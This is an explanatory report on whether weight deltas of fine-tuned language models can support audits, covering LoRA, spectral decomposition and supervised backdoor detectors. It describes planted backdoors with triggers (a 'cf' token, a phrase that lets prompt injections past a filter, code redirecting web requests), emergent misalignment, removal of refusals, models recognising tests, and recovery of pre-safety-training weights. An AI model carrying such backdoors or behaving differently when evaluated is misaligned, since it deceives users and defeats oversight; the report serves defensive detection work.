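# Can Weight Deltas Alone Support Audits of Fine-Tuned Language Models?

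## What is a weight delta, and why audit one without running the model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, arranged in matrices and set by training. Instead of training a model from scratch, most organisations take an existing one and train it a little further on their own data, for example to write a certain kind of code or answer in a company's house style. This extra training is called fine-tuning, the model it starts from is the base model, and the resulting model is a fine-tune. These terms are relative, so even a finished chat assistant is the base model for any model fine-tuned from it.

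Many fine-tuned models are shared through Hugging Face, a company whose website lets anyone upload and download models. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists over 3 million models. Constellation Research, quoting a 2026 report by the company, counts 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, with about 180 to 210 more added each day in the first seven months of the year. Someone who downloads one of these models receives a file of numbers and a stranger's description of what the model does, and an audit checks whether that description is accurate.

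If the auditor holds the weights of both models, one way to begin is to subtract. The weight delta is what the fine-tuning changed, matrix by matrix:

ΔW = W(tuned) − W(base)

A base weight matrix W turns an input vector a into an output Wa. Given the same input, the fine-tuned matrix outputs Wa + ΔW·a, so ΔW·a is exactly what fine-tuning adds to that matrix's output (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025, *Watch the Weights*). This is exact only for a single matrix. In the whole model, fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, so later matrices receive different inputs, and adding up the deltas does not give the change in the final text.

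### How a delta is stored, and how to take it apart

In a full fine-tune, every weight in the transformer layers (the repeated blocks that make up nearly all current language models) may change, so the delta is as large as those layers are. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper way. They freeze the base weights and train two thin matrices, B and A, for each matrix they want to adapt. The delta is the product of the two:

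ΔW = BA

If the original matrix has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is a small number such as 4 or 16. In practice a constant scaling factor multiplies the product BA, and an auditor has to include it. The pairs of thin matrices together form a LoRA adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, each pair has 131,072 numbers to store instead of 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues cut the file for one tuned version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An owner can also add BA to the base weights and publish the sum, which looks like a full fine-tune until someone subtracts the base. Different pairs of B and A can give the same product.

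A delta with millions of entries is too large to read directly. The usual tool for breaking it up is the singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, called its singular value. The piece's output points along u, and its size is the amount of v in the input multiplied by σ. In symbols, ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with the strongest piece first.

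In a toy layer with two inputs and two outputs, the base matrix might have the rows (1, 0) and (2, 4), and the tuned matrix the rows (4, 3) and (3, 3). Subtracting the base matrix from the tuned one gives a delta with the rows (3, 3) and (1, −1). This delta maps the input (1, 1) to (6, 0), and the input (1, −1), which has the same length, to (0, 2). No other input of that length gets a larger response than (1, 1). The two inputs point along the delta's singular directions, which split the delta into two pieces. The stronger piece responds to the sum of the inputs and changes the first output, with a strength of 3√2, or about 4.24. The weaker piece responds to the difference between the inputs and changes the second output, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Removing the weaker piece leaves a rank-1 matrix with the rows (3, 3) and (0, 0), which a LoRA adapter could store as the column (3,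 0) times the row (1, 1).

A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 rank-one pieces per matrix. The delta of a full fine-tune can have thousands, and only experiments can show whether the few strongest contain the change an auditor cares about.

### What an auditor might be looking for

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a secret condition, called the trigger. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, give a crude example: an adapter that outputs "HACKED" whenever the prompt contains the token "cf". Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, planted a more harmful backdoor in a small coding model, which writes correct code until the prompt mentions a certain project name, and then writes code that sends web requests to a different host. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin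 (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that a trigger can also be the topic of the prompt, or a reference to events later than the model's training data, rather than a specific string.

A fine-tuned model can be broadly misaligned without a trigger. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained security holes. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of the tuned model's responses were misaligned, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned responses. This is called emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) define it more narrowly in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Under their definition, fine-tuning must cause the increase in misaligned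 behaviour, both the prompts and the bad content must lie outside the domain of the training data, and a mere loss of ability does not count.

Developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and other people remove that safety training with further training or suppress the refusals by editing the model directly. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models of this sort on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies. It found them largely by keyword search, so most of their makers were not hiding what they had done. An auditor's concern is the models that have been changed in this way but aren't labeled.

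Betley and colleagues directly compared misaligned models with models that had lost their refusals and found that they behaved differently. Their models fine-tuned on insecure code typically still refused explicit harmful requests, while models tuned to comply with such requests did not show the broad misalignment. The targets can still overlap, since the same team made models whose misalignment appears only when a trigger is present.

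Any check for these things will make mistakes. Its true positive rate is the share of bad fine-tunes it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean ones it flags. In Bulut's main experiment, a language model read a one-page summary of each delta and flagged 40 of 47 backdoored fine-tunes (85%) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). If that false positive rate carried over to a public hub, which nobody has shown, 200 clean uploads a day would produce four or five false alarms, and a sweep of 3 million clean models would produce about 66,000.

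Both rates depend on the auditor's threshold for flagging a fine-tune. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a check scores a random bad fine-tune above a random clean one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A method can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at a chosen threshold. One simple script that Bulut ran on the same summaries reached an AUROC of 0.838 but flagged none of the 47 at the threshold he had fixed beforehand.

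### Four auditors and what each holds

A hub such as Hugging Face receives adapters from strangers. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the defender has the adapter's weights but not the training data, the trigger, or any record of the model running. The base model is usually public, so the hub can compute the delta. But fine-tuning always moves the weights, and movement alone means nothing, according to *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that operate software tools. *SilentCall* instead asked whether a poisoned model's weights had moved further than those of a clean model trained with the same recipe on the same data, minus the poisoned half. A hub has no such clean model to compare with a stranger's upload.

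A service that trains on customers' data has much more to work with, because it runs the training itself. It has the data, the recipe, the base model and the delta, and it can train as many clean models for comparison as it is willing to pay for. But having the data doesn't guarantee that the service will spot a problem. Betley and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with a dataset of number sequences that often included numbers with ugly associations, such as 666 and 911. A moderator who screens such a file for harmful text will find very little.

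A customer who receives a model update from a supplier has both the old and new weights, and a brief that says what the update should change. Bulut calls this task update review, and assumes the customer also has enough computing power to make clean fine-tunes for comparison, but doesn't know the trigger and has no poisoned examples. The brief matters because a change such as redirecting web requests to a new host may be an attack or may be what the contract asked for.

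A regulator has only what the law lets it demand. That might be both sets of weights and the training records, or only the access a paying user gets, in which case there is no delta to inspect. The methods above assume the auditor is a hub or a downstream user, so any claim about how well they would work for a regulator is extrapolation.

### Why not simply run the model?

Running a model reveals a backdoor only if a test input happens to meet the secret condition that triggers it. The weights determine the model's behaviour on every input, including those nobody has tried, so whatever produces the hidden behaviour must be in them. This is the best reason for examining weights, but it applies only where there is a trigger. Misalignment that appears in a fifth of answers will show up in a modest test, and a short list of harmful requests should expose a model that no longer refuses. Even for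 backdoors, the argument is weaker than it seems, because finding one may not require the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the output probabilities of the base model and the fine-tune on ordinary text that didn't contain the trigger. For backdoors they had not trained to be undetectable on such text, this comparison did as well as any other method they tried.

Speed is another reason to audit without running the model. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues argue that running every adapter on probe inputs is too slow for a hub with thousands to screen. How slow it is depends on the probe. Bulut also tried a check that runs the base model and the fine-tune once each on six example tasks, or twelve passes in all. The same reviewer caught 46 of the 47 backdoored models using the output of this check and 40 using the weights. The difference could be chance, but it offers little evidence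 that the weights work better.

Another worry is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The AUROC, here the chance that a model scores a random test above a random real conversation, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Models can therefore often tell the two apart, but it is much less clear whether they act on it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two experiments on this. In one, steering models' awareness of being tested changed their safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. In the other, adding or removing stated awareness had small effects at most. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside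 evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. It also cites evidence that the ability to recognise tests grows with model size, which makes the worry weakest for small models, such as the models of about 4 billion weights or fewer studied by Bulut, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues and by Petrowitsch and colleagues.

Even if all three reasons are sound, they don't supply a method. A matrix can contain the cause of a behaviour without any auditor being able to find it, and Petrowitsch and colleagues note that an attacker can in principle make a backdoor undetectable. In an experiment at the Alan Turing Institute, reported in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave a frontier language model, GPT-6 Astra, a small base model and two adapters as plain text. Astra could not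 run code and had to say which adapter was malicious. When the malicious adapter had a persona that always lied or ran a scam, Astra picked it in 23 of 32 trials. The argument from unknown triggers recommends reading the weights to find backdoors, but when the malicious adapter carried one, Astra picked it in 13 of 32 trials at one setting and 17 of 32 at another, about what guessing would give. Astra never worked out what any of the malicious adapters did.

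### Kinds of check and kinds of result

"Weight-based" is a loose term in this literature, and some methods described that way also run the tuned model. This report therefore separates the evidence into four classes.

| Class of check | Does text pass through the tuned model? | What the auditor examines | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-only | No | The delta | Twenty statistics computed from each adapter (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) |
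| Mixed | Yes | Internal states, along directions taken from the delta | The input monitor of Zhong and Raghunathan |
| Activation-based | Yes | Internal states | Average difference between the two models' internal states on generic text (one of the methods that Petrowitsch and colleagues compare) |
| Behavioural | Yes | Outputs or output probabilities | The twelve-pass comparison by Bulut |

The mixed class causes the most confusion. Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer, then run the model and flag any input whose internal state aligns unusually closely with one of them. The delta determines which directions to monitor, but detection requires running the model on an input that contains the trigger, so their detection rates don't show what a weight-only check can do. A weight-only check may still involve some computation with a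 model. Bulut's script evaluates a single block of the network on isolated tokens, and Petrowitsch and colleagues translate deltas into words using a tool fitted by running the base model on ordinary text. In both cases, no text passes through the tuned model.

Checks also differ in what they report. The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues labels an adapter "benign" or "poisoned" without describing what the adapter does, so anyone who takes down an upload or refuses a delivery because of that label has to trust the detector's error rates. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) defines a more ambitious task, which is to take a base model, a fine-tune and any plain-language question about how they differ, and answer it in plain language.

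A method that only ranks possible triggers has less to establish, but the auditor must then test them. One of the methods of Petrowitsch and colleagues ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the fine-tuned model has learned to respond to it. The trigger ranks first or second unless the hidden behaviour dominates the training data. But the trigger ranked just as high in a control model they trained on the same prompts, trigger included, with normal answers. The ranking shows which tokens the model learned to detect, but to find out whether one of them triggers any hidden behaviour, the auditor has to put it in a prompt and run the model.

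## How can deltas be compared when they are huge and can be written in many ways?

A program that labels a fine-tune as clean or suspicious usually learns from other fine-tunes, so it has to compare one delta with another. This is harder when the deltas are large. The complete delta of a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. A rank-16 LoRA adapter is far smaller, with 131,072 numbers per 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. If it changes two such matrices in each of 32 layers, it contains about 8.4 million numbers and takes up about 17 megabytes.

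Even the simplest learned detector is hard to train on a full matrix. A linear classifier multiplies each entry by its own coefficient and adds up the results, so it needs 16.8 million coefficients per label for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, while collections of labelled fine-tunes contain thousands of models. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues, 2024) reports that such classifiers often have more than a billion coefficients in total. Its method reduces this number by multiplying the matrix by a small set of learned input vectors and classifying the results. Training takes under ten minutes for one layer.

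So size is manageable. The harder problem is that two files with quite different numbers can describe the same change to the same model.

### Two ways to write the same change

Only the product of an adapter's two factors affects the model. Take any invertible r by r matrix G, and replace B with BG and A with G⁻¹A. The new product is

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

so the delta is the same. At rank 1, G is just a number. The rank-1 adapter in the toy layer of the previous section had B = (3, 0), written as a column, and A = (1, 1). With G = 2, the file would hold (6, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). With G = −1, it would hold (−3, 0) and (−1, −1), and a program that compared files entry by entry would judge it the exact opposite of the original. At rank 16, G has 256 free entries for each matrix the adapter changes.

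LoRA training starts from a random matrix A, so two runs on the same data can reach similar deltas through very different factors, even if nobody intends it.

The other ambiguity lies in the network itself. Its hidden units, the intermediate values it computes between input and output, have no natural order. Suppose a layer has two hidden units, and the base model's output weights are [1, 0], so the output copies the first unit and ignores the second. Fine-tuning changes the output weights to [1, 0.1]. Now swap the two units, moving each one's incoming weights along with its output weight. The network computes exactly the same function as before the swap, but its delta looks very different:

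| Model | Output weights | Delta from the base |
|---|---|---|
| Base | [1, 0] | none |
| Tuned | [1, 0.1] | [0, 0.1] |
| Tuned, then reordered | [0.1, 1] | [−0.9, 1] |

The second delta is more than 13 times as long as the first. It also makes the incoming weights seem to have changed, although fine-tuning did not change them in this example.

In general, reordering turns a weight matrix W into PWQᵀ, where P reorders its outputs and Q its inputs (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026, *Interfaces and Modules*). The neighbouring matrices must be reordered to match. One feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden units, and the number of ways to order them has more than 9,000 digits. Attention layers, which let the model combine information from different positions in the text, allow further rearrangements. Each of their parallel units, called heads, compares two sets of vectors by their dot products,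 which don't change if the components of both sets are reordered in the same way. The heads themselves can also be reordered.

### Why a shared base helps

The ordering of hidden units is a serious obstacle to comparing networks that were trained separately. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) introduced three algorithms that line up the units of such networks so that mixtures of their weights still work. Reordering isn't always enough, so *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) used a broader class of transformations to get the same result for independently trained GPT-2 models.

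Honest fine-tunes of one base mostly avoid this problem because training moves each weight in small steps from its starting value and does not swap units. An experiment in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) supports this. It shuffled the hidden units in the feed-forward layers of chat or instruction-tuned versions of four models, each with about 7 to 8 billion weights. Shuffling lowered the cosine similarity between tuned and base weights by 0.93 to 0.99. Since cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, the fine-tunes had almost certainly kept nearly the same weights in nearly the same order. Two pairs of independently trained models had similarities of only 0.09 and 0.16 without shuffling.

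Horwitz and colleagues measured how much a common starting point helps a detector. They trained 500 small image classifiers from random weights and another 500 from one shared model, which had been trained for only a single pass through other images. Each classifier learned 25 of 50 possible image classes, and a linear detector then predicted from the weights which ones. Its accuracy was 84.4% when the models shared a start and 50.2%, no better than guessing, when they didn't. When the team added 1,050 models from three other ancestors to a training set of 350 models from one ancestor, the detector's accuracy on the original family fell from 84.4% to 72.4%.

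This is a reason to use a separate detector for each base model, which is practical for a hub. The same team counted about 250,000 Hugging Face models with a recorded origin and found that 20 families covered half of them. A shared base helps because every adapter then modifies the same underlying weights, as *Adapters as Data* (Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2026) explains for image adapters. An uploader could still reorder the units on purpose as a disguise, which a later section discusses.

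### A standard form for adapters

Sharing a base does nothing about the ambiguity in B and A, but linear algebra can remove it. The singular value decomposition depends only on the product BA, so all pairs of factors with the same product give the same pieces. Multiplying out BA and decomposing the result would work, but it means searching 16.8 million entries for at most 16 pieces. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, a method published in March 2026, get the same pieces from the thin factors in four steps:

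1. Split B into Q_B R_B, where the columns of Q_B are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, and R_B is a small r by r matrix. This is called a QR decomposition. Do the same for A turned on its side: Aᵀ = Q_A R_A.
2. Multiply the two small matrices to get an r by r core, M = R_B R_Aᵀ. The delta is now Q_B M Q_Aᵀ.
3. Find the singular value decomposition of the core, M = Û Σ V̂ᵀ.
4. Carry the directions back to full size: U = Q_B Û and V = Q_A V̂. These are the output and input directions of the delta, and Σ holds their strengths.

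For the toy adapter with factors (3, 0) and (1, 1), R_B is 3 and R_A is √2. The core is their product, the single number 3√2 (about 4.24), which is the strength found in the previous section. Rescaling the factors to (6, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) changes R_B to 6 and R_A to √2/2, but the core is still 3√2.

The short route takes much less computation than direct decomposition. For a d × k matrix of rank r, the number of operations grows with (d + k)r² + r³ instead of dkr. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of rank 16, these expressions equal about 2.1 million and 268 million. In Han and colleagues' timing test, the short route took 0.78 milliseconds and direct decomposition took 73 milliseconds.

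The result still isn't quite unique. Flipping the signs of both u and v leaves a piece unchanged, but a fixed convention settles the signs. Two equally strong pieces can also be rotated into each other without changing the delta. Near-ties are more troublesome, because a tiny change in the delta can mix two pieces of similar strength. A program that compares pieces in order of strength will then greatly overstate the difference between the two deltas.

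### Handling the ambiguity in the network or in the data

An earlier approach, by Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, leaves the factors as they are and uses a network, GL-net, in which G cancels out. GL-net multiplies B by a learned matrix Φ on the left and A by a learned matrix Ψᵀ on the right, which shrinks their long sides from thousands of entries to about 32. It then multiplies the two results together:

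(ΦBG)(G⁻¹AΨᵀ) = ΦBAΨᵀ

The resulting 32 by 32 matrix no longer contains G, and an ordinary neural network can take it as input. GL-net also works on adapters of different ranks. After training only on rank-4 adapters, it mostly kept its accuracy on ranks up to 32, though it did worse at rank 1.

Putterman and colleagues compared GL-net with four simpler methods on adapters they had trained themselves. In one test, the methods had to predict whether each of ten kinds of object had appeared in the images used to train an adapter. Across 2,046 adapters to an image generator, GL-net was right 90.4% of the time. A plain network that received the raw factors was right 49.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. A network that received only the singular values, without the directions, reached 65.6%.

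The pattern was different for their 2,000 language-model adapters, which modified Qwen2, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The team had trained them on varying selections of science questions with random training settings. Singular values alone explained 98.3% of the variation in the adapters' test accuracy, almost as much as GL-net's 98.7%. When the task was to identify which of 19 sources had supplied the questions, singular values scored 55.1%, GL-net 60.5%, and the best reader, which took the fully multiplied-out deltas, 62.5%. The strength of an adapter's pieces therefore seems to reveal most of how well it performs. Identifying its training data is much harder and seems to depend more on the directions of those pieces.

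W2T removes the ambiguity before any learning starts by converting each adapter to the standard form. It then turns each piece, with its two directions and its strength, into a token, which is a short list of numbers that a transformer can process. One transformer combines the tokens for each matrix, giving stronger pieces more weight. Another combines the matrices, using a marker for the layer and type of each. Because the conversion has already removed G, any standard architecture could replace these transformers.

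Most of the benefit comes from the conversion. When Han and colleagues skipped it and gave their network the raw factors, its results on face adapters fell close to those of networks that ignore the ambiguity. The tokens matter less on that task, where GL-net reached an AUROC of 0.895 and W2T reached 0.896, so the reasons to prefer W2T come from its other tests.

### What W2T could read, and what it couldn't

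W2T's most impressive result comes from 10,000 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about 3 billion weights. Each adapter was trained with randomly chosen settings on the full training set of ARC-Easy, a collection of school science questions. For adapters held out of its own training, W2T predicted ARC-Easy test scores with a correlation of 0.99 and an average error of 0.32 percentage points.

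However, all 10,000 adapters learned from the same questions. They differed in settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and the number of passes through the data. These settings affect how far the weights move, and the Qwen2 results show that the strengths of the pieces can predict accuracy almost by themselves. W2T's predictions may therefore reflect how thoroughly each adapter was trained. That would be useful for sorting a library of adapters, but it might not help detect backdoors, because a backdoored adapter can be trained as thoroughly as a clean one.

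Three other collections test whether W2T can recover information about the training data. The image adapters modify Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and the text adapters modify the same Llama model. The F1 score for a label is high only if a reader finds most of the adapters with that label and raises few false alarms. Macro-F1 averages these scores equally across labels, so failure on a rare label lowers it as much as failure on a common one.

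| Training data for each adapter | Number of adapters | What W2T had to recover | AUROC | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 images of one celebrity | 10,177 | 40 facial attributes | 0.90 | 50.4% |
| One photograph of a bird | 11,788 | 312 attributes of the bird | 0.74 | 18.3% |
| One text | 20,000 | 28 emotions | 0.61 | 5.7% |

Some of the gap between faces and emotions probably reflects the amount of training data, not just the difference between image and language adapters. The bird adapters come from an image generator too, but each was trained on only one picture, and the AUROC drops to 0.74. The larger number of bird labels could also contribute to the drop, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

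A retrieval test supports the same conclusion. Han and colleagues used the version of W2T trained to predict ARC-Easy accuracy to find adapters trained for the same task as a given adapter. The pool held 1,296 adapters, split almost evenly among four tasks. When the given adapter had been trained on a single example, the closest match shared its task 38% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. With 256 examples, the closest match shared its task 71% of the time. Results varied a lot by task, and on mathematics problems W2T ranked the pool less well than a direct comparison of the raw weights did.

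This is somewhat encouraging for an auditor, because a harmful fine-tune usually uses many examples that push the model the same way, such as the 6,000 insecure coding tasks of Betley and colleagues. Its delta may therefore be easier to read than that of an adapter trained on one text. But the auditor also needs to identify something more specific than an emotion. No list of 28 labels includes "sends web requests to a different host when the prompt names a certain project". The Qwen2 adapters were trained on far more than one example each, and the best reader still identified their sources only 62.5% of the time, although sources that all supply science questions may be hard to tell apart by any method. These experiments give no good evidence that a reader can recover detailed content from a language model's delta, and they do not settle whether it can give a simpler verdict, such as clean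 or backdoored.

### Full fine-tunes have a different spectrum

The readers above take LoRA adapters as input. A full fine-tune has no B and A, so G is no longer an issue, but its delta has no short form either. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) fully fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion weights and measured how widely the energy of each delta, the sum of its squared strengths, was spread across directions. The participation ratio, which gives an effective number of directions, was roughly 385 for Qwen2.5 and 345 for Llama 3.1. A LoRA adapter has comparable energy in at most r directions.

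This limits what an auditor can learn from the strongest pieces. If a delta has a participation ratio of 385, as usually defined, its 16 strongest pieces hold at most about a fifth of its energy, compared with all of it in a rank-16 adapter.

LoRA and full fine-tuning also change the tuned matrix itself in different ways. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the strongest singular directions of tuned matrices with those of the base. After LoRA training, some of these directions resembled none in the base matrix, and the team named them intruder dimensions. They appeared in Llama 2 models tuned with LoRA at ranks up to 256. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them, and neither did LoRA with the usual scaling at rank 2,048, where it begins to behave like full fine-tuning.

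Xie and Alanwar explain the difference with a threshold. A new direction stands out in the tuned matrix only if its part of the delta is strong enough relative to the base matrix's singular values. They calculate the required strength for each layer from the base weights alone. Full fine-tuning stayed 100 to 200 times below this threshold. LoRA adapters often crossed it, but how often depended on the base model. With the same recipe at rank 256, intruders appeared in 91% of Mistral's layers and none of OLMo-2's.

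An intruder dimension is therefore a clue to how someone trained a model, but not much of a clue to why. Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruder dimensions in ordinary models tuned for mathematics, code and chat. These dimensions make the model forget some of what it knew. In one Llama 2 model, shrinking the top intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength reversed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. A detector trained on clean full fine-tunes may flag every LoRA model as abnormal, and a cut-off set on Mistral may not work on OLMo-2. Spectral features can still help to find backdoors when the clean and bad examples share a base model and a training recipe, as the next section describes.

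### What merging hides when the base is unknown

When an owner merges an adapter into the base weights W and publishes only the sum, W′ = W + BA, an auditor who has W can subtract it to recover BA, apart from rounding errors. The low rank of BA will show that the owner used LoRA. Without W, the auditor can't determine the delta's rank, strengths or directions, because any guess at BA fits some possible base. Han and colleagues list merged adapters among the cases W2T doesn't yet handle.

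The best remedy is to find the base model. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compares singular values and directions across models to find which are related, and shuffling the hidden units did not affect the lineage score in *Training Leaves Traces*. The match has to be exact, though. If a third party fine-tuned the chat version of a model and the auditor subtracts the original version, the delta will also contain the developer's chat training, which may have changed the weights much more than the third party's fine-tuning did.

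If the base was never published, an auditor may be able to recover it from several of its fine-tunes. The method in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) starts by averaging a set of merged LoRA models to estimate the base. It subtracts this estimate from each model, keeps only the r strongest components of each difference as an estimate of that model's adapter, subtracts the estimated adapters from the models, and averages the results to get a better estimate of the base. Repeating these steps recovered the base of an image classifier almost perfectly from five fine-tunes, and the method can process a 7-billion-weight Mistral model in under five minutes. The paper presents the method as an attack, since it can restore a model to its state before safety training, but it would also give an auditor the missing W. It needs several LoRA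 fine-tunes of the same base, which a hub might have but a customer with a single delivered model would not. It also relies on each change having low rank, so it cannot separate a full fine-tune's changes from an unknown base.

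## Can a classifier trained on labelled adapters flag a backdoor?

A supervised detector learns to distinguish clean adapters from backdoored ones using examples of both. Its builder turns each delta into a fixed list of numbers, called features, fits a classifier that combines them into a score, and chooses a threshold above which the detector flags an adapter. Attackers don't label their uploads, so the builder usually has to make the backdoored examples too. The standard method is poisoning, which means adding examples to an adapter's training data that pair the trigger with the attacker's chosen answer.

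### Reading the whole delta

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first backdoor detector built for adapters. Its main adapters changed the query and value matrices in each of the 32 attention layers of Llama-2-7B. For each changed matrix, the detector multiplies B by A and takes the product as input, which gives 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or just over a billion numbers. Using the products removes the ambiguity in the factors and gives adapters of every rank the same shape. A convolutional layer, which slides learned filters across the matrices, shrinks the input, and a few ordinary network layers then classify the adapter as clean or backdoored.

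In most settings, the team made 250 clean and 250 backdoored adapters from samples of the same dataset, poisoning 5% of the examples for the backdoored ones. The triggers included rare words such as "cf", a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical style. The team trained the classifier on 400 of the adapters and tested it on the other 100. Its average accuracy was between 98.3% and 100% on eleven combinations of dataset and attack for Llama-2-7B. Classifiers for six other base models did about as well. In one setting, 100 training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy. The classifiers did much worse on attacks that were missing from the training set, as the next section describes.

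It is less clear what the classifier learned. When Sun and colleagues replaced the convolutional layer with one that only averages blocks of entries, accuracy fell to 50%. With a layer that instead kept the largest entry of each block, accuracy was 89%. Positive and negative entries cancel in an average, so these results are consistent with a change in either the size of the entries or their arrangement. The team lists explaining backdoor patterns in weights as future work.

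### Twenty numbers per adapter

Because a simple backdoor maps a trigger to a fixed response, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected it to sit in a few singular directions that dominate the rest of the delta. Their detector computes five statistics for each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in a single layer, for a total of 20 numbers per adapter. It computes the strengths of the pieces from the thin factors, using the shortcut from the previous section. The table below shows the five statistics for the toy delta with rows (3, 3) and (1, −1), whose two pieces have strengths of 4.24 and 1.41.

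| Statistic | Definition | Toy delta |
|---|---|---|
| Largest strength | σ₁ | 4.24 |
| Frobenius norm | Square root of the sum of the squared entries | 4.47 |
| Concentration | σ₁ divided by the sum of all strengths | 0.75 |
| Entropy | −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, where pⱼ is piece j's share of the summed strengths | 0.56 |
| Kurtosis | Average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the squared variance; high if a few entries are extreme | 1.63 |

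Doubling every entry of a delta doubles the largest strength and the norm but leaves concentration, entropy and kurtosis unchanged. The detector therefore has two measures of size and three of shape. A delta with one piece has a concentration of 1 and an entropy of 0, while one with 16 equally strong pieces has a concentration of 0.06 and an entropy of 2.77. If the hypothesis is right, backdoored adapters should have higher concentration and lower entropy than clean ones.

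The classifier is a logistic regression. It puts the 20 numbers on a common scale, multiplies each by a learned coefficient, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. The team sets the threshold using adapters held back from fitting the coefficients. If all the poisoned adapters score above all the clean ones, the threshold is a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest poisoned score. Otherwise, it is the value that maximizes the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

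The team built a separate detector for each of three base models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. They fitted and calibrated each detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on another 50 of each. Half of the poisoned adapters had the trigger "cf" and half had the phrase "Important update:", and 1%, 3% or 5% of their training examples were poisoned. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly.

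A detector that flags none of 50 clean adapters could still raise a fair number of false alarms in use. If its false positive rate were 5.8%, it would have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of the 50. Real uploads are also more varied than these test adapters, which all had rank 16 and changed the same layer.

### A single norm statistic

In May 2026, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) presented a detector that needs only one number. Lelle fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B as a filter that labels each prompt as benign or as a prompt injection, which is text meant to override a model's instructions. To plant a backdoor, Lelle copied injection prompts from the training set, put the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of each copy, and added the copies back with the label "benign". Anyone who knows the phrase can then get an attack past the filter.

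Each of the 30 poisoned adapters was trained on 546 ordinary examples and 15 to 24 poisoned ones, with three random seeds for each number of poisoned examples. The seed fixes the random starting values, the order of the training examples and which examples are poisoned. On average, the backdoor let through 31% of triggered attacks at 15 poisoned examples and 94% at 24. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95%, so a normal test would not have revealed the backdoor. Four clean adapters with different seeds were trained for comparison. All 34 adapters had rank 16 and the same training settings, and each changed 196 matrices, seven in each of the model's 28 layers.

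Lelle computed 19 statistics for each adapter. The most successful one starts from the typical size of an entry in each matrix's delta:

s = ‖BA‖ / √(dk)

Here ‖BA‖ is the Frobenius norm of BA, which has d rows and k columns. The adapter's score is the standard deviation of s across the 196 matrices, so it measures how unevenly the fine-tuning changed them. Every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one, so the AUROC was 1.0.

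The margin between clean and poisoned scores was narrow. Clean scores ran from 1.024 to 1.052, and the lowest poisoned score was 1.062, all in units of 10⁻⁴. The gap of 0.010 is about a third as wide as the clean range. Lelle describes it as about an order of magnitude relative to the clean spread, which these figures don't support.

The separation is unlikely to be due to chance, even after a search through 19 statistics. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would rank all four clean adapters below all 30 poisoned ones only about once in 46,000 tries. The false positive rate is much less certain, because the threshold was the highest of the four clean scores and the detector therefore could not have flagged any of those four. A fifth clean adapter trained in the same way would have a one-in-five chance of scoring above the other four and being flagged.

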